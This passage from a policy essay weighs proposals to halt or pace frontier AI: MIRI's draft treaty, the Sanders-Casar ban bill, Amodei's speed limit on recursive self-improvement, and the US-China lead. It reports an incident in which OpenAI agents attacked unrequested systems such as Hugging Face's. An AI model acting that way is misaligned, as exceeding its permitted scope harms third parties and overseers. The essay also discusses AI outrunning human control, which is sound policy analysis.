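The halt would last until developing AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that alignment methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. MIRI's team does not think governments are ready to sign, so it proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty.

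### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to impose a halt in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

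The bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president or Congress that disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, even if they wanted AI to advance.

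A third provision covers "precursor" traits, any of which could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that a single trait is enough to make a system illegal, and that the list includes the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves say current models have. If that reading is right, the bill would outlaw existing systems and so go well beyond a halt, which would leave them in use.

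Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, and he hopes some Republicans would support it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the full bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies have nevertheless endorsed the full bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

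*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also supports the ban by citing promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Under a law, the companies would no longer decide when that point had come.

### Why most proposals would bind everyone

Few advocates of a halt ask one company to stop alone. Scott Alexander described the problem with doing so in a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, which considered whether people worried about AI should campaign against the companies building it. He argued that a campaign would most hurt the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to companies that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence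 from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048, using invented dates.

In its draft, MIRI makes the same point about countries. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so only a halt that covered everyone would prevent this.

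"Someone else will do it" is a good argument against a company halting alone, and most advocates of halting accept that. They propose stopping the other developers too. Refuting that proposal would require showing that the main powers could not reach or enforce an agreement. Alexander thought a deal with China sounded "really hard", but he conceded when policy specialists asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment.

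The Sanders-Casar bill is a partial exception, because it would stop American companies before other countries had agreed to anything. Roll Call reports that Casar responded to objections by saying that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to rely on voluntary commitments, but it does not address the fear that China would pull ahead. To address that fear, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls. By MIRI's estimate, the government would have about six months to make progress before the United States lost its lead.

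Some British campaigners also want their country to go first. A commentary for the defence think tank RUSI argued that Britain should prohibit superintelligence and was well placed to lead internationally. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban, but the government said a ban was not the right approach.

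### Lost benefits and a halt that never ends

Halting AI would delay whatever good it could do, but Bengio argues that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" to avoid a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. MIRI's draft would preserve some of the benefits by letting people go on using existing models and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

A halt of several decades would long delay the benefits of powerful AI. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is far too generous an assumption, a halt that removed a 10 per cent risk of extinction would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay, as long as it lasted less than about 14 years. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, the limit would be about 28 years.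 The case for a very long halt therefore depends on a higher estimate of the risk, on lower expectations of AI, or on counting the future generations who would never live if humanity died out.

Critics can also argue that a temporary halt may become permanent. The conditions in the 2025 statement are vague enough that opponents of AI could always say they hadn't been met, and scientists may find it hard to agree that a system is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. MIRI's team replies that nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they could shorten if they later thought it safe. The team is at least as worried that a halt would end too soon, because leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

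### A sudden jump afterwards

If chipmakers kept producing during a halt, the first developers to resume would have far more compute than when they stopped. Suppose the largest affordable training run grows fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. After a two-year halt on training alone, developers could make a 144-fold jump at once, without the intermediate models in which they would have seen problems emerge.

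On the same assumptions, a six-month pause would produce only about a 3.5-fold jump, so this is mainly an objection to long halts. MIRI's draft treaty would partly address the objection. Its ban on research, if it worked, would reduce the 144-fold jump to 16-fold. The coalition could also raise the compute limits gradually while the treaty was in force, instead of removing them all at once.

A gradual return is possible only if the treaty ends in an orderly way. If it collapsed, a country with a large stock of chips could quickly resume AI development. Governments could guard against this by dismantling the chips and the factories. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's team decided against that because it would make the treaty harder to accept and would sacrifice safe uses of existing AI. Their proposal relies instead on monitoring and enforcement to catch a defector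 in time.

### Whether there is anything to study during a pause

A pause may come too early to be useful. If the worst problems appear only in systems near human level, as Anthropic suggested in 2023, researchers who stopped at GPT-4 would have spent six months studying a model that did not have them. It might be better to pause later, when there is more to learn and the danger is closer.

This objection is stronger against the 2023 letter than against a halt now. Researchers now have much more capable models to examine, and they would keep them during a halt. Even in 2023, the Future of Life Institute wanted the time for writing common rules as well as for laboratory work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare". He and his co-authors would spread its development over many years, perhaps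 a decade, instead of one year.

MIRI's draft gives two reasons not to wait for the ideal moment to halt. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a halt planned for just before that point may come after it. And once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks.

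MIRI's team doubts some people's view that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. Early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would also need honest work from systems whose honesty they could not yet establish. The team accepts that the plan could work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but calls depending on it "an irresponsible gamble".

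### The power needed to enforce it

A worldwide halt would give governments broad powers to track chips, inspect data centres, question researchers and forbid some kinds of research. One of the two governments in charge at first would be China's. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers. It suggests narrow legal authority, transparency and joint control between countries as safeguards, and points out that the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

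The draft's main reply is that the alternative is worse. If a company built superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. That is a serious danger, but a treaty can also be compared with options that would require less global surveillance, such as strict national regulation. Someone who thinks these options would keep AI safe has good reason to prefer them. MIRI's team rejects them because regulators, like companies, do not know how to align superintelligence.

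The research ban is also meant to limit how intrusive enforcement has to be. At the current pace of algorithmic progress, people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary computers, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. According to the draft, governments probably could not monitor home computers and would be wrong to try. The ban would restrict the work of some thousands of specialists to spare everyone else from surveillance, but a discovery that drastically cut the need for compute would undermine this arrangement.

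## The case for keeping the lead while slowing down

A developer or country in front can also slow down without giving up its lead. Dario Amodei argues for this in two essays from September and November 2026. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January, Amodei already called AI an existential risk but considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would press on if democracies held back.

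### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this recursive self-improvement, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. His claim about speed gained support in November, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

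His second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, because milder ones had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

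Faster progress and misbehaving agents make a slowdown more valuable, but autocracies could still press on, which was the objection he himself had raised in January. His answer is that democracies are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead.

He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. That is a good reason to slow down now rather than in 2023, but it is an equally good reason to halt.

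Amodei rejects a halt chiefly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Leicht (2026) adds a tactical reason in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. A country that halts may have to resume later from a worse position, whereas one that paces its development can speed up when it is comfortable with its security and slow down when its institutions cannot cope.

### How a lead becomes time for safety work

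Amodei's limit on slowing down without an agreement, the size of the lead, follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up in nine months. If the Americans continue at half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the Chinese catch up in 18 months.

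| American speed | Time until China draws level | American progress in that time | Delay compared with full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 9 months | None | 9 months |
| Half | 18 months | 9 months' worth | 9 months |
| Three-quarters | 36 months | 27 months' worth | 9 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay is always nine months. That is less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and it leaves the Americans with no lead. To stay three months ahead, they could delay by only six.

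Slowing the rival makes the lead last longer. Suppose restrictions on chip exports held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal speed. With the Americans at half speed, China would need 36 months to catch up, and the slowdown would have delayed American development by 18 months instead of nine. If the Americans stopped altogether, China would catch up in 12 months. Export controls therefore strengthen the case for a moderate slowdown over a unilateral halt, which may be why Amodei wants both slower development and tight controls. If both countries agreed to slow down in the same proportion, the Americans would keep their whole lead.

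A single company can slow down for less time than a country can before losing its lead. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a sixth of a nine-month lead, but half of a three-month one. This helps explain why Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), although it looks short to people who worry about extinction.

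The example assumes that a rival can overtake the leader only through its own work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by stealing models or research secrets, or by distilling American models, which means training its own on their output. Frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. They would therefore have to use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve their security, because without it they might have no lead.

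Parrack also thinks that measuring the lead in months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack roughly estimates that, at equal capability, this might let the American lab do research about 1.9 times as fast. The lab could then use its whole lead for safety work and still pull ahead again. Parrack considers how this argument could fail, for instance if China pooled its compute in one project and the United States could not. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute, which weakens the argument. But if they manage this partly by learning from American models, a slower American frontier would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than the table suggests.

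Some critics oppose giving up any of the lead. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with President Trump on keeping it. Parrack replies that developing AI at full speed also loses time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October, so a steadier pace might set the country back little or not at all.

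Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination. Bauschard also argues that Amodei's position is contradictory, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is not obvious that the country that builds it will still control it. Amodei can answer that this is why he would use part of the lead to work on safety. The question about military domination is harder for him, because democracies could safely slow down by more than he allows if a few months' advantage would not be decisive.

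### Evaluators first, then companies, then China

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and report incidents. They also help assess the company's training process as well as its finished models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its researchers are already using that model to build the next one.

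Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess it. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

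In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". A company that slowed down alone would have only a few months before its nearest rivals caught up, but under an agreement they would slow down with it. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would need government support.

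Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects to a few firms writing the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. His objection is strongest against a private agreement, where the companies that benefit from the rules would also write them. A law passed in the open would give smaller developers and the public a say. Even then, legislators would rely heavily on the largest companies for information about those companies' models, so a law would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

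The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify the other side's compliance. In November Amodei described this as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### Which agreements with China would be easiest

Amodei ranks the possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, dangerous uses of AI. Shared testing would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and full pacing the hardest.

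The difficulty rises because each step requires both governments to reveal or give up more. Neither gains much from letting terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, so both would give up little by banning such uses. Shared testing would require them to reveal something about what their models can do. A speed limit on self-improvement would require each to know how the other's developers use their best models internally, which satellites cannot detect. Under full pacing, each would also have to give up the chance of overtaking the other or getting further ahead.

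Starting with the easy agreements could build trust and get inspectors used to working together. But shared testing and bans on narrow uses would not slow down either country's research. Until the two governments reached the harder agreements, democracies could still slow down only by using up some of their own lead.

It is also unclear what China would get from the hardest agreements. In the nine-month example, a deal that slowed both countries equally would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual one. Amodei's third step has the same difficulty, since he asks China to cooperate while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips. American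 negotiators can use the restrictions as leverage only if they are willing to relax them in exchange for something.

In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but concedes that the study was about the public and not the leaders who would negotiate. Governments' interests may outweigh an insult from a company's chief executive, but leaders who need public support for a deal would find it harder to get.

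### Who agreed on 12 September

Amodei published the first essay on Saturday 12 September. Within hours Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised OpenAI would have them too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). By that night Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had also agreed in public (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented two days earlier.

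In these statements, Altman promised a specific measure that outsiders could later check, while Musk promised nothing. No one specified in the quoted replies how much slower development should be. It was easy to agree on the word "pacing" partly because, as Leicht complains, "no one knows what that means" in practice.

The agreement also met political resistance. Two days after the essay, Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech noted on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. Their silence had lasted only a few days, but it suggests that a chief executive's endorsement helps little when the plan needs the support of a hostile government.

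### The law Amodei wants

The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
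3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

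The fourth principle is the newest. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He does not want to forbid using AI for small parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have long done. A waiting period guarantees some time between one model and the next, whatever the model can do, so nobody has to decide exactly when AI assistance becomes self-improvement. Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

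The fifth principle requires more judgement, because someone has to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow research whether or not anyone could measure a model's safety. He still supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. He expects its decisions to be disputed because risk assessment is poor, but thinks that is better than leaving companies to weigh the public's safety against their own benefits.

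Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises much of Amodei's essay but strongly agrees with both positions. These positions also count against the theory that Anthropic simply wants favourable rules, since a company looking for protection would normally ask for a single national standard and a shield from liability.

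### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic announced several steps of its own with the November essay, which Amodei calls experiments, not permanent commitments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it at once. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

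Parekh also reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior capability leads. Anthropic put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

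These measures address different dangers. The pause in releases reduces misuse and costs Anthropic revenue, but does little to slow recursive self-improvement, because the company can still use unreleased models in its own research. The security work protects the lead from theft. Only the waiting period, the pretraining delay and the staff moves slow capability research. The staff moves may matter most of the three, since a senior researcher who changes jobs may be away from that research for much longer than two weeks.

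### Whether companies should set the pace

David Sacks had challenged Anthropic to slow down on its own to show that its September call was not a bid for favourable rules, and by November it had partly done so. Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei's reasoning would explain the difference, because a company with a lead of a few months could lose most of it by waiting 90 days alone. But a company that wanted to look careful without giving up much would also choose a short wait, so the difference does not settle whether the call was sincere.

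In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but does not think the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A common speed limit tends to keep companies in their existing order, so the leader has a commercial reason to favor it even if it also makes everyone safer. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", which went ahead in November and raised $81 billion (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

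The November principles partly answer Karpf's objection, because they would let public agencies stop companies, including Anthropic. But until a legislature adopts something like them, Anthropic decides how long it waits.

### Whether it is slow enough

Other critics think the plan does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50, though he thought the only safe course was to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the figure to 85. He calculates that even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, six more generations of models would add only 84 days before AI escaped control. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should delay doing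 so whatever its competitors do.

The delay would probably be shorter, because research would continue with older models during the waits. Lifland estimates that a 14-day period, if a developer kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a 60-to-90-day period, the median delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, generously assuming that the period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but Lifland still calls the waiting period promising and wants it to be longer.

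If the estimates are roughly right, the plan is cautious even by Amodei's own standard. With a nine-month lead, the United States could impose the 60-to-90-day wait on all its developers and still be ahead of China when AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has reason not to plan on using the whole lead, since nobody can measure it exactly and theft could shorten it. The agency he proposes could lengthen the wait, and the capability thresholds might add more delay.

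Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how much time safety work needs. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. If the work takes many years, as Lifland expects, a nine-month lead would not give developers enough time, whatever pace they chose.

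## Whether a rival would build it anyway

The inevitability argument starts from the prediction that somebody else will soon build powerful AI, whatever we do. In the Second World War, a similar prediction about Germany led the United States and Britain to start what became the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Germany had set aside the idea of a bomb before the American project was fully under way.

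### The race against Germany

Germany was a plausible rival in building an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the outbreak of war the German army had the world's first military office for nuclear energy. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the Allied work, reasoned that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him later recalling that he never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against the Germans.

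Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, trace the army's withdrawal from the project to December 1941. The war was going worse, and army ordnance had to concentrate on weapons that would produce results within about nine months. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists and concluded that a bomb would not be ready during the war. Werner Heisenberg, who led the research, expressed scepticism at the meeting, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Fewer than a hundred people continued the research, which was mostly basic science with some work on reactors. The whole effort cost about $2 million from 1939 to 1945, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost.

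Historians disagree about the German scientists' motives. Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists deliberately avoided progress, even on a reactor, so that politicians would not ask them for a bomb. Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, finds that Heisenberg and his colleagues clearly knew their work could lead to atomic bombs, but were ambivalent about it. On either account, Germany was not making a serious attempt to build a bomb.

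American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was losing interest. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a memo from that June by the physicist Arthur Compton, who warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that equally good scientists with the same knowledge would make the same choice. The Germans did know much the same physics, but they thought a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either, so unlike the Americans, they did not think they were in a race.

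The Allies discovered this gradually. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there were reasons for doubt. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race to some of them in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, after the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

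Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, in December 1944. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the whole purpose of his being there had gone. He had also been shocked that March, when Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein writes that no other scientist left when the race turned out to be imaginary, though he notes that Rotblat may have had other reasons for going.

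According to Rotblat, the colleagues who shared his original motive most often stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

It was reasonable to start the Manhattan Project in 1942, since even a modest chance that only Hitler would have an atomic bomb was terrifying. The Nuclear Museum quotes Groves's rule, which was to assume a full German effort "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary". But it is very hard to prove that a rival has no secret project, and by the time the Allies could prove it about Germany, they had other uses for the bomb. A developer that builds AI only because of a rival has the same problem, unless it decides in advance what evidence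 about the rival would make it stop.

The mistake also affected when the world got nuclear weapons. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on a bomb without credible reports of a German one, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. Physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but if Walker is right, nobody would have had one in 1945.

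### How far China trails

Unlike wartime Germany, China has developers who publicly release models not far behind the best American ones. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

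The gap seemed to be closing over the summer. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 per cent worse than American ones in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, the Moonshot model Sacks pointed to in July, beat Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, in a general text ranking and cost 40 per cent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent.

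Percentages like these can hide large differences, because two models can both score above 90 per cent on an easy test even if one is much more capable. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 looked far weaker on difficult cybersecurity tasks. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

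By December the general rankings also showed a wide gap. On 8 December no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares this 18-point gap with one of four points in January. Most of the increase came from a change of tests in the autumn, but the last six points came from new models, which in little more than a month raised the best American score by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

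*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. That is close to the long-run average and within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The summer's talk of parity therefore looks premature, but it would also be premature to claim that China has dropped out. The top Chinese developer keeps changing, from DeepSeek to Moonshot to MiniMax, which supports Gul's point that China has a rotating cast of strong companies. A setback at one would do little to delay the others.

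### Chips and borrowed progress

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, though Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200. The difference in compute between American and Chinese labs is still very large. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, a more recent Nvidia chip, which is more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute. That ratio is ten times the one Parrack estimated for leading labs in the two countries. It may be higher partly because it uses DeepSeek, which is much smaller than Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

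Chinese companies have built good models despite the controls, but the controls have probably slowed them and changed what they build. DW (2026) reports that Chinese firms responded to the restrictions by concentrating on dozens of open-source models using "good enough" technology. These models were also cheaper for a while, but in the December figures the Chinese model GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. Ahmed blames China's difficulties on export controls, domestic chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

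Lack of compute may hurt China more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in 2026. A laboratory that uses AI this way needs chips to run its AI researchers as well as to train new models.

Some of China's progress may also depend on America's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the weak cyber results are consistent with distillation. A model trained on another's answers might do well on common tasks without learning rarer skills. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, an American halt would slow them too.

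Supporters of export controls have to be careful about arguing that China will build powerful AI on the same schedule whatever America does. If the controls hold China back, American decisions already affect when China will have it.

### What China is trying to build

Some Chinese developers say they want to build AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. These statements suggest that China has serious competitors who would go faster if they could.

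China's government has talked more about using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation at home.

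Open models are further evidence that China is mostly following and spreading existing AI. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models, yet Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of its launch. This evidence is limited, because open models also win customers and weaken American competitors. And a country that wanted to race but lacked chips would build efficient models, learn from the leader and emphasise applications, so it might look much like one that did not want to race.

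The evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI is stronger than the evidence that China is in a national race to superintelligence. The difference matters because a company with too few chips is a much slower rival than a state prepared to spend whatever it takes. But the companies could become the basis of a national effort if China's leaders decided to pool the country's compute in one project.

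American behaviour could help cause that change, as Rendall and colleagues fear. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. Compton could not see what Germany was doing and assumed the worst. Americans can see much more of China's AI industry, but they need to know what its government will decide later, partly in response to them.

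### Technologies people held back from

Several cases of restraint in biology show that competition does not always make people build whatever they can. These cases differ in how much anyone stood to gain by going ahead anyway.

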